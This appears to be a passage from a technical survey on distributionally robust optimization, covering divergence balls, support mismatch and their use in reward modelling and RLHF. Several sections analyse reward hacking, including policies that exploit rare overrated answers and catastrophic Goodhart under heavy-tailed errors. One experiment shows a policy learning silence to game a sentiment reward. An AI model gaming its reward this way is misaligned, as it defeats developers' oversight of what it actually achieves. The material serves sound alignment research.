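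In the five-answer example from the previous section, the losses are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and the ungraded sixth answer has a loss of 1. For total variation, the adversary takes probability from the answers with the lowest loss and gives it to the sixth. For reverse KL, Lagrange multipliers give a worst-case loss of

$$1-e^{-\rho}\prod_i(1-\ell_i)^{\hat p_i}$$

once the sixth answer receives any probability.

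| Radius ρ | KL ball | Reverse KL ball | Total variation ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.114 | 0.170 | 0.180 |
| 0.5 | 0.155 | 0.444 | 0.570 |
| 1 | 0.182 | 0.663 | 1 |

If the sixth answer's loss rose to 1,000, the worst case at ρ = 0.1 would still be 0.114 in the KL ball, but about 95 in the reverse KL ball and 100 in the total variation ball.

Below a radius of about 0.0035, the reverse KL adversary puts no probability on the sixth answer, which is unseen. Shifting probability among the graded answers increases the divergence with the square of the shift, while moving probability to an unseen answer increases it in proportion to the amount moved. Small shifts among the graded answers therefore use less of the radius. As a result, a very small ball can contain distributions with unseen outputs even though its worst-case distribution has none.

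Love and Bayraksan give an f that is zero for ratios of at least 1 − β and infinite below that. Here f∞ = 0, so putting probability on unseen outcomes adds nothing to the divergence. The robust loss is then (1 − β) times the average loss in the sample plus β times the highest loss of any possible outcome.

These worst cases also bound the loss of a policy outside the ball. The total variation ball of radius 0.1 contains the mixture that follows the sample 90% of the time and gives the sixth answer 10% of the time. The mixture's loss cannot exceed the robust loss of 0.18, so the sixth answer's loss cannot exceed (0.18 − 0.9 × 0.08)/0.1 = 1.08. But the developer had to know the highest loss among all possible answers to calculate 0.18, so the developer learns nothing new from the bound.

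This is a serious problem for a reward model. An outcome is an answer together with its grade, and nobody knows the grade of an ungraded answer, so the adversary can choose both. If grades run from 0 to 1 and the loss is the absolute error, the adversary can always find an error of at least ½, and an error near 1 if the reward model scores any answer near 0 or 1. The resulting penalty discourages extreme scores on all answers, but it doesn't help the developer find the answers that the reward model overrates.

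### An electricity plan and a stock of goods

Love and Bayraksan show popping in the electricity-planning problem they also use for KL. The planner first chooses how much capacity to build for two generators, then runs them under uncertain demand and availability. Love and Bayraksan drew six of the problem's 1,280 possible scenarios. In one version, they treated the most expensive of the six as known but never observed, and the other five as observed once each.

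With reverse KL and a radius of 1.107, the worst-case distribution gave the unobserved scenario a probability of 0.63. The maximum possible at that radius is 1 − e^(−1.107), or 0.67. The distribution fell short of this because it also gave more probability to two of the observed scenarios (0.11 and 0.13) than to the other three (0.04 to 0.05 each).

If a scenario really had a probability of 0.63, five independent draws would all miss it less than 1% of the time. The radius comes from Ben-Tal's formula for a 95% confidence region. The region is so wide because it must cover six probabilities at once, and because the formula is a large-sample approximation that Love and Bayraksan applied to five observations. They chose a small problem to make the behaviour visible, so the size of the effect doesn't show how large it would be with more data.

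Gao and Kleywegt tested reverse KL with larger samples on the newsvendor problem, in which a seller chooses a stock level before knowing demand. Each unsold unit and each unit of unmet demand cost 1, and demand could be any whole number from 0 to 100. They drew samples of 50 and 500 from two demand distributions and set each radius so that the ball would contain the true distribution with more than 95% probability.

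In one case the true demand was the number of heads in 100 fair coin tosses, which is almost always between 35 and 65. The worst-case distribution in the reverse KL ball had a large spike at 100, separate from the rest of the distribution. With 50 observations the spike was so large that Gao and Kleywegt considered the solution too conservative. For the other distribution, in which higher levels of demand are less likely, reverse KL again put unrealistic spikes at the boundary. A Wasserstein ball, which takes into account how far probability moves, gave smoother worst cases for both.

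The spike sits at 100 only because the list of possible demands ends there. Suppose the seller keeps 50 units in stock and the modeller extends the list to 200 without changing the radius. The spike moves to 200 at about the same size, and the cost at the spike rises from 50 to 150 without any new data. Gao and Kleywegt point out that the range of possible outcomes is often unknown, so its limit may be arbitrary. They compare how plausible the worst-case distributions look, but don't measure what the resulting stock levels would cost on new demand. The problem is at least as bad for texts, since the list of possible outputs includes every string up to the length limit.

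### Sets that exclude unseen outcomes by definition

Much of the literature avoids such spikes by using what Kuhn and colleagues call restricted ambiguity sets, which Ben-Tal and colleagues introduced in 2013. These sets contain only the distributions Q within the radius that satisfy Q ≪ P̂. If P̂ is the empirical distribution of a sample, the adversary chooses only one weight per observation, and finding the worst case becomes a finite convex problem.

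Total variation shows exactly what the restriction removes. An adversary with radius ρ discards the share ρ of the sample with the lowest losses and moves that probability to the highest loss available, so the robust loss is

$$(1-\rho)\times\text{average loss over the worst }1-\rho\text{ of the sample}\;+\;\rho\times\text{highest loss}.$$

The highest loss is the largest one in the sample for the restricted set and the largest of any possible outcome for the unrestricted set. In the five-answer example at ρ = 0.1, these losses give 0.10 and 0.18 respectively.

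Kuhn and colleagues note that most work on total variation sets uses the restricted version. The claim that f-divergence balls only reweight the data may therefore be true of the sets in question, but because of the added condition rather than the divergence. The condition is easy to miss because some authors write the divergence as an average of f(Q/P̂) under P̂, which is defined only when Q ≪ P̂. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found this definition of total variation in earlier theory on robust reinforcement learning, which had therefore implicitly required absolute continuity.

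### States that training never reaches

Lu and colleagues remove that condition and show what can go wrong. In reinforcement learning, an agent moves through states, and its action in each state affects which state comes next. The agent learns in a training environment such as a simulator, but its designers want it to perform well in any environment close to that one. For every state and action, the designers place a total variation ball around the training distribution of the next state. They judge a policy by its expected total reward under the worst distributions in these balls.

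The example has a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at each step, and a bad state, which gives 0. Each episode has three steps and starts in the good state. In training, the good state always leads back to itself. From the bad state, one of two actions leads to the good state with probability p and the other with a smaller probability q. The problem has two versions, which differ only in which action is better.

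The argument for the lower bound runs as follows.

1. In the worst environment within the balls, the agent moves from the good state to the bad one with probability ρ at the first step. The choice of action in the bad state therefore affects the robust value.
2. The worst environment lowers the chance of return by ρ for either action, so the better action keeps its advantage of p − q. An agent that would choose wrongly loses ρ(p − q) of robust value in each episode.
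3. In training the agent never visits the bad state, so the two versions produce identical data. No algorithm can choose correctly in both, and in at least one of them it chooses wrongly half the time or more.
4. After K episodes, the expected regret in that version is at least Kρ(p − q)/2. Regret here is the total shortfall in robust value compared with the best policy.

With ρ = 0.1, p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the regret is at least 20 after a thousand episodes and 200 after ten thousand. Lu and colleagues extend the example to longer episodes and obtain a lower bound proportional to ρHK, where H is the number of steps per episode.

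With the KL ball around graded answers, the robust objective left out the unseen answer. Here the objective includes the unseen state, but the training data contain nothing about how to act in it. The problem becomes learnable if the designers can start the agent in any state or have a data set that covers the relevant states. For a reward model, the equivalent is having someone grade the missing answers.

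Lu and colleagues show that learning from training experience alone becomes possible if the lowest robust value across all states is zero, an assumption they call vanishing minimal value. The example violates this assumption because an agent in the bad state still has some chance of returning to the good one. The assumption holds if there is a "fail state" that gives no reward and that the agent cannot leave. In their application to inventory control, the fail state is an emergency state.

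The assumption works because the adversary moves probability ρ to the state with the lowest value. If that value is known to be zero, the agent knows the state's contribution without visiting it. The rest of the worst-case value is 1 − ρ times the lowest expected value over distributions whose probabilities are at most 1/(1 − ρ) times those in training. These distributions are absolutely continuous with respect to the training distribution, so the agent can learn what it needs from states it can reach. With S states and A actions, the algorithm finds a policy within δ of the best robust value after on the order of min(H, 1/ρ)·H²SA/δ² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors.

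The drawback is that the unseen state no longer affects which policy is best. This is appropriate when the unseen state is one where a robot has crashed, because no later action matters, but not when good and bad actions in that state have different results, as in the two-state example.

### What later work does about unreachable states

The July 2026 revision of Lu and colleagues' paper keeps the assumption and applies it to two-player games, where the agent faces an opponent as well as an uncertain environment.

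In *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) avoid both fail states and assumptions about coverage by changing the divergence to Pearson χ² or KL. They prove that their algorithms learn near-optimal robust policies for balls in these divergences from training experience alone. They argue that these divergences treat uncertainty more smoothly than total variation and are not affected by rarely visited states.

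The table of f∞ values suggests a simpler explanation for states that training cannot reach. Both divergences have infinite f∞, so their balls allow no transition that is impossible in training. In the two-state example, the agent need not learn about the bad state because no environment in the set leads there. But the resulting policy has no guarantee if the deployment environment does.

The claim about rarely visited states is also too strong for KL. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed with a KL set can grow in inverse proportion to the smallest positive transition probability under the best robust policy. So rare transitions still matter, because a KL ball can include distributions in which they are much more common than in training.

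Lu and colleagues make a similar point about total variation. If the good state led to the bad one in training with probability 2^(−H), every state would be in the support of the training distribution. But the agent would need exponentially many episodes in H to learn anything about the bad state, so the hardness result would still hold.

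## A language model that gives every text some probability

A developer can object that the ball in the previous two sections should be centred on the language model itself, because the graded answers are a sample from it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It turns its scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Because an exponential is never zero, every finite text that the generation rules permit has positive probability, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash*.

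The objection is correct. If P̂ is such a model, every text is in its support, and every policy that writes these texts satisfies Q ≪ P̂. Step 1 of the support argument still holds for KL, but it no longer rules out any text. Within a KL ball, the rarer a text is under P̂, the more divergence it takes to raise that text to a given probability.

### Where exact zeros return

Some texts get zero probability again if the developer centres the ball on the finite sample of graded answers. Truncated sampling also creates zero probabilities. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable next tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. If four tokens have probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04, top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps the first three and never produces the fourth. Wu and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.95 in their experiments,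 with a limit of 32,768 tokens per response.

Truncating a little probability at each step can remove most of it over a long text. If truncation removed the full 5% at each of 100 steps, the remaining texts would have a total probability of 0.6% under the untruncated model. A policy that samples from an ordinary softmax can produce the removed texts, so its KL divergence from the truncated model is infinite. A developer who graded answers from a truncated sampler therefore can't treat the untruncated model as the distribution that produced them.

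### The price of a rare set of texts

Let A be a set of texts, such as all answers that exploit one flaw in a reward model. Suppose A has probability p under P̂ and probability m under Q. As in the previous section, even scaling gives the smallest divergence, so Q should multiply every text in A by m/p and every other text by (1 − m)/(1 − p). This gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\hat P)\ \ge\ m\log\frac{m}{p}+(1-m)\log\frac{1-m}{1-p}.$$

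When m = 1, the right-hand side is log(1/p), measured in nats because all logarithms here are natural. An OpenAI post on Goodhart's law describes a policy that reaches this minimum by drawing from the model repeatedly and returning the first answer that falls in A.

For the Pearson χ²-divergence, the same even scaling gives a minimum of (m − p)²/(p(1 − p)). The largest probability that a χ² ball of radius ρ can give to A is therefore

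$$m_{\max}=p+\sqrt{\rho\,p(1-p)},$$

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The table compares a KL ball with two χ² balls. The second χ² radius, 580,000, gives a one-in-a-million set the same probability as the KL ball does.

| p | KL cost of m = 1 | Largest m, KL radius 10 | Largest m, χ² radius 10 | Largest m, χ² radius 580,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 6.9 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 0.76 | 0.003 | 0.76 |
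| 10⁻²⁰ | 46.1 | 0.23 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 460.5 | 0.02 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 8 × 10⁻⁹⁸ |

A text of fifty tokens has probability 10⁻²⁰⁰ if each token has probability 10⁻⁴ given those before it. A policy within a KL divergence of 10 nats from the model can still produce this text about one time in fifty. When a set's probability p under P̂ is very small, the largest probability m that a distribution in a KL ball of radius ρ can give it is roughly ρ/log(1/p), which falls slowly as p shrinks. In a χ² ball, the largest m falls with the square root of p, so such a text is practically impossible even though its probability under P̂ is positive.

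How far a policy must be from the model depends on the total probability of the set of answers it is limited to. An ordinary fifty-token answer has a probability of only about 10⁻¹⁵ if each token has probability one half, so a policy that always gave that exact wording would be 35 nats from the model. But if a thousandth of the model's answers make the same point in any wording, a policy that always makes that point can be only 6.9 nats away.

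### Best-of-N as a yardstick

Best-of-N sampling shows how much optimization a nat represents. Suppose no two answers have the same score, and let u be the fraction of the model's answers that score below the selected one. The density of u is N·u^(N−1), and averaging the logarithm of this density gives

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The result is 0.6 nats for N = 4, 3.2 for N = 64 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. OpenAI's GPT-3-era post reports that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-N needs an N of around 60,000 to reach 10 nats.

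At equal KL divergence, however, best-of-N is much more restricted than a general policy, because it cannot multiply any text's probability by more than N. Suppose the original model has a one-in-a-million chance of returning an answer from some set. Best-of-N with N = 60,000 returns one at most 5.8% of the time, while a general policy within 10 nats of the original model can do so up to 76% of the time. The KL divergence alone therefore doesn't show how far a policy has moved towards a particular rare failure.

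### Whether a large ball still gives a useful guarantee

If the ball is the set of shifts that a reward model must handle, a developer could enlarge it until it covers the rare text, but this would weaken the guarantee. Suppose a reward model has an average loss of 0.08 on ordinary answers and a loss of 1 on a set with probability p = 10⁻⁶. The set is so rare that the ordinary average is still almost exactly 0.08. With a radius of 10, however, the ball contains a distribution with an average loss of 0.78, so any upper bound on the loss across the ball must be at least nearly ten times the ordinary average.

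The ball needs a radius of at least 460.5 to include a policy that always outputs the text to which the language model gives probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. A ball of that radius also contains every policy that always outputs the same single text, if the model gives that text a probability of at least 10⁻²⁰⁰. If any of these texts has the highest possible loss, the robust loss equals that loss, as it does for a total variation ball of maximum radius.

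A smaller radius gives an informative bound only if failures are rare enough, so the developer must find out how rare they are. Wu and colleagues give the standard calculation. If n independent answers contain no instance of an event, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 8,192 answers, the bound is 0.00037. Because log(1/0.00037) is 7.9, a sample of that size with no failures can't rule out a policy that fails every time and is 7.9 nats from the model.

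Suppose the developer wants every policy within 10 nats of the model to fail at most 10% of the time. By the KL formula, the model's own failure probability must then be at most about 10⁻⁴⁵, and confirming this by sampling would take around 2 × 10⁴⁵ answers with no failures. For a χ² ball of radius 10, a failure probability of 0.001 is low enough, and about 3,050 answers with no failures suffice. But the χ² guarantee covers far less optimization. Best-of-N stays inside the ball only up to N = 21, and no policy in the ball is more than 2.4 nats from the model.

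### Whether reinforcement learning leaves practical support

The most direct evidence about the rarity of the texts that training reaches comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces a learned reward model with an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with the correct one. Since exact support excludes nothing, Wu and colleagues study what they call empirical support, which is the set of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in a fixed number of attempts. They compare each trained model with the model it started from and sort the questions into four groups.

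| Trained model | Both solve | Only the trained model | Only the starting model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Each question received between 256 and 8,192 attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. Every trained model lost more questions than it gained, though some by only a few. Yet the trained models were generally much more likely to succeed on the first attempt. On a set of hard graph-colouring problems, ProRL solved 96% on the first attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model. Both models solved all the problems when given 2,048 attempts at each.

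There were also cases of expansion. On Boxnet, a planning task, ProRL solved 49% of the problems within 16,384 attempts, and the starting model solved 35%. On graphs with twenty vertices, ProRL solved 88% of the problems at the first attempt and the starting model solved none, but the starting model reached 90% with 4,096 attempts. Whether an ability counts as new therefore depends on how many attempts are allowed. Wu and colleagues suggest that expansion may occur because training helps a model combine steps it could already perform separately, or because it makes the model's answers follow the required format more reliably.

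The losses do not follow from the KL-penalized objective itself. Wu and colleagues prove that its exact solution multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor of at least one, so the chance of success in any number of attempts cannot fall. Real training departs from this solution, and they say that finding the cause would require experiments that change one component at a time. In one comparison, on the Minerva mathematics benchmark, supervised training on the same data gained 28 questions and lost 18, whereas an RLVR method called DAPO gained 12 and lost 34.

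*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yang Yue and colleagues, reports that the reasoning paths of models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) already lie within the base model's sampling distribution, and that the range of problems a model can solve often narrows during training. Six RLVR algorithms performed similarly. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, did introduce new reasoning patterns.

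ProRL's developers disagreed with Yue and colleagues, arguing that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) also takes the opposite side from Yue and colleagues in its title. A curriculum presents training problems in a chosen order, usually from easy to hard. This could help when a solution needs two steps that each succeed one time in a thousand, because the model then finds the whole solution only about once in a million attempts. If easier problems first make one of the steps reliable, it finds the solution about once in a thousand.

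These studies offer limited evidence about reward hacking. They count the questions a model answers correctly, while support mismatch concerns individual outputs, especially bad ones with high scores. A trained model may also answer a question that its starting model could already solve, but with a text that the starting model would almost never write.

Even if training stays within the base model's practical support, it can easily produce answers that are missing from the reward model's graded sample. If the base model gives a particular flawed answer once in 100,000 attempts, a graded sample of 10,000 answers will miss it about 90% of the time. A training run that draws a million answers will almost certainly produce it, and if the reward model overrates it, training will make it more common.

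### Heavy-tailed errors in a small ball

A KL ball can also restrict the policy. A small radius often protects against reward errors on very rare texts, because a policy can't concentrate on those texts without a large KL divergence. But the policy can still give them a little probability, and if the reward error on them is large enough, that is sufficient to make the expected error large.

Kwa and colleagues make this precise for a proxy reward that equals true utility plus an error. Take all outputs with a reward above a threshold t and raise their total probability to c/t, for some constant c. Average reward rises by roughly c or more, since each of these outputs scores at least t. The KL cost is at most about

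$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\Pr(\text{reward}>t)}.$$

A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive a, Pr(reward > t) exceeds e^(−at) once t is large enough. Then −log Pr(reward > t) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence tends to zero as t rises, while the gain in expected reward stays at c or more.

For example, suppose the chance of a reward above t is t⁻³, for t of at least 1. Raising the probability of rewards above 1,000 from 10⁻⁹ to 0.01 adds about 15 to the average and produces a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of rewards above one million to 10⁻⁵ adds the same amount, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the chance is e^(−t) instead, the tail is light, and raising the average by 10 requires a divergence of at least 7.6 nats.

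If true utility is light-tailed, a policy with a KL divergence near zero has almost the same average utility as the base model. Some policies therefore earn arbitrarily high reward with no improvement in utility. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, though "catastrophic" doesn't mean that the policy is worse than the base model.

A χ² limit would block this example. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy can raise the average reward by at most the square root of the product of its χ²-divergence from the base model and the reward's variance under that model. The variance here is 0.75, so a gain of 15 requires a χ²-divergence of at least 300. This protection requires finite variance, which some heavy-tailed distributions lack.

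The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training produces them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence both grow during ordinary training with a KL penalty. They also tested two open reward models and found scores broadly consistent with light tails. Starling 7B's scores were close to normally distributed on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, though its scores on random tokens were harder to classify. Strictly speaking, a model with a finite input length cannot have a heavy-tailed reward, because it has finitely many possible inputs and so a highest score. The practical question is whether the scores look heavy-tailed over the range that an optimizer can reach.

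A direct search for high-scoring token sequences gave little reason for concern about Starling. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and its log-probability under the language model was about −1,340. Using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise average reward by about 0.02. With the same divergence, a policy could instead draw every answer from the top 1/600,000 of the model's ordinary answers. Kwa and colleagues searched only a small part of the possible sequences, so they could not rule out worse cases.

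Light tails alone do not guarantee that optimizing a proxy reward raises utility. Kwa and colleagues prove that utility grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens if utility is unbounded, utility and error are both light-tailed, and the two are independent. They acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice. In their counterexample, utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the error is normal with variance 4 when utility lies between −1 and 1 but zero otherwise. The proxy is right on average at every level of utility, but selecting for ever higher proxy reward brings average utility back to zero, its original value, because the highest proxy scores come from outputs with utility between −1 and 1 and large errors.

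### A base model that imitates people

Developers want the policy to stay close to people they trust, but they can only keep it close to a base model that imitates those people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al., 2024) shows that a policy can be close to the imitator without being close to the people. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, and the imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand but otherwise matches the person. The person's KL divergence from the imitator is only about 0.001. A policy that copies the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person.

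The softmax objection therefore counts against the developer. A finite KL limit would rule out everything the trusted person would never do if the base model gave those things zero probability, but the base model gives every text some probability, so the limit rules out no text.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The argument has four steps.

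1. Take any explanation of how the trusted people behave. Now add a clause: after some event that has never happened before, they act to maximize reward.
2. If the clause takes Δ extra bits to write, the new explanation starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the old one.
3. The two explanations make identical predictions until the event happens, so no amount of earlier data changes their relative weights.
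4. When the event happens, the imitator still gives reward-maximizing behaviour a share of about 2^(−Δ). By the log(1/p) formula, a policy can switch to that behaviour for about 0.69 nats per bit.

The divergence from the imitator that this requires depends on how simple the event and the reward function are, not on how long the imitator has trained. With more training data, fewer simple events remain that have never happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one grows extremely slowly. The result matters for safety only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, which they assume. The ideal imitator is impossible to compute, so whether the argument applies to real language models is an empirical question.

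An experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, tested part of this claim. The policy wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, the unchanged model wrote the student's, and the reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies. Each conversation was 256 tokens long, and the policy had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because the base model predicted more silence once the conversation had fallen silent.

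With 10 nats, the policy also moved toward silence but kept it up less reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, rated the base model's conversations better than the 10-nat policy's in 85% of comparisons, and better than the 20-nat policy's in 89%. Ten nats correspond to an event with a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even that share of real conversations, so the policy was probably further from the human data than from the model. At the same total budget, silence made up at least as large a share of the teacher's turns in longer conversations as in shorter ones. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend limiting total KL divergence instead of the average per token. The experiment does not test the theory's assumption that behaviour that maximizes reward is generally simple.

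A limit on total variation would do worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that the best policy under such a limit raises the probability only of actions that maximize expected reward, even if the base model is a perfect copy of the trusted people. Their proposed remedy keeps the KL limit but measures it from a different base model. This model gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation assigns to it, and uses the remaining probability to ask a person for help. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, an action that the trusted people would never take has probability zero again. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this model.

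### Few graded answers near the starting model

Reward hacking can occur inside a small KL ball without extreme errors or novel situations. Rashidinejad and Tian (2025), in *Sail into the Headwind*, show that it can happen with three possible answers and rewards between 0 and 1. They study methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of answers that people have compared, without fitting a separate reward model. In their example, the data cover the good answer A well, but a bad answer C appears in only one comparison. Rashidinejad and Tian calculate that even if A's true reward is higher by 1, a person prefers C about 27% of the time, because people's choices are partly random. If the person prefers C in that one comparison, DPO learns to raise C's probability relative to A's.

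They prove that, for any number of comparisons from two upwards, there are problems where DPO and two related methods, IPO and SimPO, have at least about a 10% chance of losing more than 0.15 of true reward compared with the best available policy. The result also covers χPO, Huang and colleagues' method that adds a χ² penalty, if the penalty is weak enough.

The failure can occur close to the starting model. The theorem allows only policies in which no answer is more than e times as probable as another. In the illustrated case, the starting model gives the three answers equal probability, so every allowed policy lies within 0.13 nats of it. C, with a probability of one third, is also well inside the starting model's support, but there are too few comparisons involving C to show that it is bad.

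This result depends on where the comparisons come from. Rashidinejad and Tian allow them to come from a model other than the starting model, as they often do when developers reuse public data sets. Huang and colleagues assume they come from the starting model, and their guarantee for χPO still holds under that assumption. In that case, a model that stays close to the starting model also stays close to the distribution of the data, which limits the reward error.

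Rashidinejad and Tian's method, POWER, drops the KL penalty and assumes an adversary who chooses a reward function that fits the comparisons but gives the policy a low reward. They prove that the resulting policy competes with the best policy that the data cover, however far that best policy is from the starting model. The guarantee does not extend to policies whose answers the data cover poorly.

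## A Wasserstein ball: moving probability to nearby outputs

If P̂ gives zero probability both to a graded answer with one comma removed and to a string of random characters, an f-divergence does not distinguish between them. Wasserstein distance does, because it uses a transport metric, which is a distance between single outcomes, to measure how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another.

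If unseen outputs lie at finite distances from the graded outputs, a Wasserstein ball of any positive radius contains distributions that give the unseen outputs some probability, so step 1 of the support argument is false. The maximum probability an unseen output can receive depends on its distance from the graded outputs.

### Transport plans and the cost of reaching an unseen output

A transport plan lists the probability γᵢⱼ that moves to outcome i from outcome j. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns P̂ into Q:

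$$W(Q,\hat P)=\min_{\gamma\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,d(z_i,z_j)\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_j\gamma_{ij}=q_i,\quad \sum_i\gamma_{ij}=\hat p_j.$$

Computer scientists also call the Wasserstein distance the earth mover's distance. Its formula contains no probability ratio, so the distance can be finite even if the two distributions have no outcome in common.

Suppose four graded outputs lie at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, each with probability ¼, and an ungraded output lies at 10. A policy that always gives the ungraded output has all its probability at 10. The four quarters must move distances of 10, 9, 8 and 7 to get there, so the policy's Wasserstein distance from the sample is 34/4 = 8.5.

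A ball of radius 0.5 excludes this policy but contains others that sometimes give the ungraded output. Position 3 is the nearest source of probability, 7 away from position 10, so the ball allows at most 0.5/7, or about 7%, at position 10. All of it comes from position 3, which holds 25%. With a larger radius, the adversary empties position 3, then position 2, and so on. The last column shows the results with the ungraded output at 100 instead.

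| Radius θ | Largest probability of an output at 10 | Positions it comes from | Largest probability of an output at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 3 | 0.005 |
| 1.75 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.018 |
| 3.75 | 0.50 | 3, 2 | 0.039 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 3, 2, 1 | 0.062 |
| 8.5 | 1 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.088 |

Gao and Kleywegt derive this nearest-first rule for losses that only record whether an outcome falls in a given set.

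A policy can also be close to the sample without sharing any output with it. One that gives outputs at 0.1, 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1, each a quarter of the time, is at Wasserstein distance 0.1 from the sample. Its f-divergence from the sample is f(0) + f∞, the largest possible value.

The definition above is Wasserstein distance of order 1. Order p raises each distance to the power p, averages, and takes the p-th root, which gives long moves more weight. With order 2 and a radius of 0.5, the average squared distance can be at most 0.25, so the output at 10 can receive at most 0.25/49, or about 0.5%, of the probability. With order infinity, no probability can move further than the radius, so the output at 10 receives none until the radius reaches 7.

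### An image that lost its contrast

Gao and Kleywegt use a photograph to show how Wasserstein distance differs from KL divergence. A device records the photograph with too little contrast, so dark pixels come out somewhat lighter and light pixels somewhat darker. The nominal distribution is the recorded image's histogram over 256 grey levels. They compare it with the histograms of the true image and of a "pathological" version that is too dark to show much detail.

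| Compared with the recorded image | KL divergence | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| True image | 5.05 | 30.7 |
| Pathological image | 2.33 | 84.0 |

Any KL ball large enough to contain the true image also contains the pathological one. A Wasserstein ball with a radius between 30.7 and 84.0 grey levels contains the true image but not the pathological one. The lower limit means that the recorded pixels must shift by about 31 levels on average to restore the true histogram.

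Both KL divergences are finite, so support mismatch does not explain this. The same thing can happen when the ball is centred on a language model that gives every text some probability, because KL divergence does not depend on how similar two texts are.

Wasserstein distance ranks the images correctly because it is based on differences in grey level, and the faulty device shifts each pixel's grey level by a moderate amount. It would be less suitable if the device had recorded too much of a white wall and too little of a black door. The true histogram would then be a reweighting of the recorded one, but Wasserstein distance would still include the full distance from white to black for the probability moved.

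### The dual formula and the worst-case distribution

For a sample of N outcomes ẑᵢ, the worst-case loss over a ball of order 1 is

$$\sup_{Q:\,W(Q,\hat P)\le\theta}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;=\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda\theta+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sup_{z}\big[\ell(z)-\lambda\,d(z,\hat z_i)\big]\Big\}.$$

The multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of distance, and λθ is the penalty for using the adversary's full transport limit θ. For each data point, the adversary chooses the outcome z that maximizes the loss minus λ times the distance from the data point to z. Staying at the data point incurs no penalty, so this maximum is never below the data point's own loss.

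For any Q in the ball, the average loss equals the average of ℓ(z) − λd(z, ẑ) under the transport plan with the smallest average distance, plus λ times that distance. The first part is at most the average of the suprema and the second is at most λθ, which proves one direction of the equality. To prove the other direction, Gao and Kleywegt use the conditions for the best λ to construct distributions in the ball whose average losses come arbitrarily close to the right-hand side.

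Suppose the four graded outputs each have a loss of 0.1, the ungraded output at 10 has a loss of 1, and no other outputs are possible. The best λ is 0.9/7 ≈ 0.129. At that value, moving from position 3 to 10 gives a net loss of 1 − 7λ = 0.1, the same as staying, and moving from any of the other three data points to 10 gives a lower net loss than staying. The formula gives 0.129 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.164. Calculated directly, moving 0.071 of the probability to 10 raises the expected loss by 0.9 × 0.071 = 0.064, from 0.1 to the same 0.164.

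The loss of an ungraded answer enters the Wasserstein dual through the supremum, whereas in the KL dual it appears only in a term multiplied by zero. If the loss at 10 rose to 1,000, the Wasserstein robust loss would therefore rise from 0.164 to about 71.5.

Gao and Kleywegt also show that if a worst-case distribution exists, there is one supported on at most N + 1 points.

1. At the best price, each data point moves to an outcome that maximizes loss minus transport cost.
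2. If two destinations tie, the adversary can split the data point's probability between them. The only choice left is how to split each point so that the total cost stays within the budget.
3. This is a linear program with one budget constraint, and such a program has a solution in which at most one point is split.

In the example, positions 0, 1 and 2 keep their probability. Position 3 keeps five sevenths of its probability of one quarter and the rest moves to position 10, so the worst-case distribution has probability on five points.

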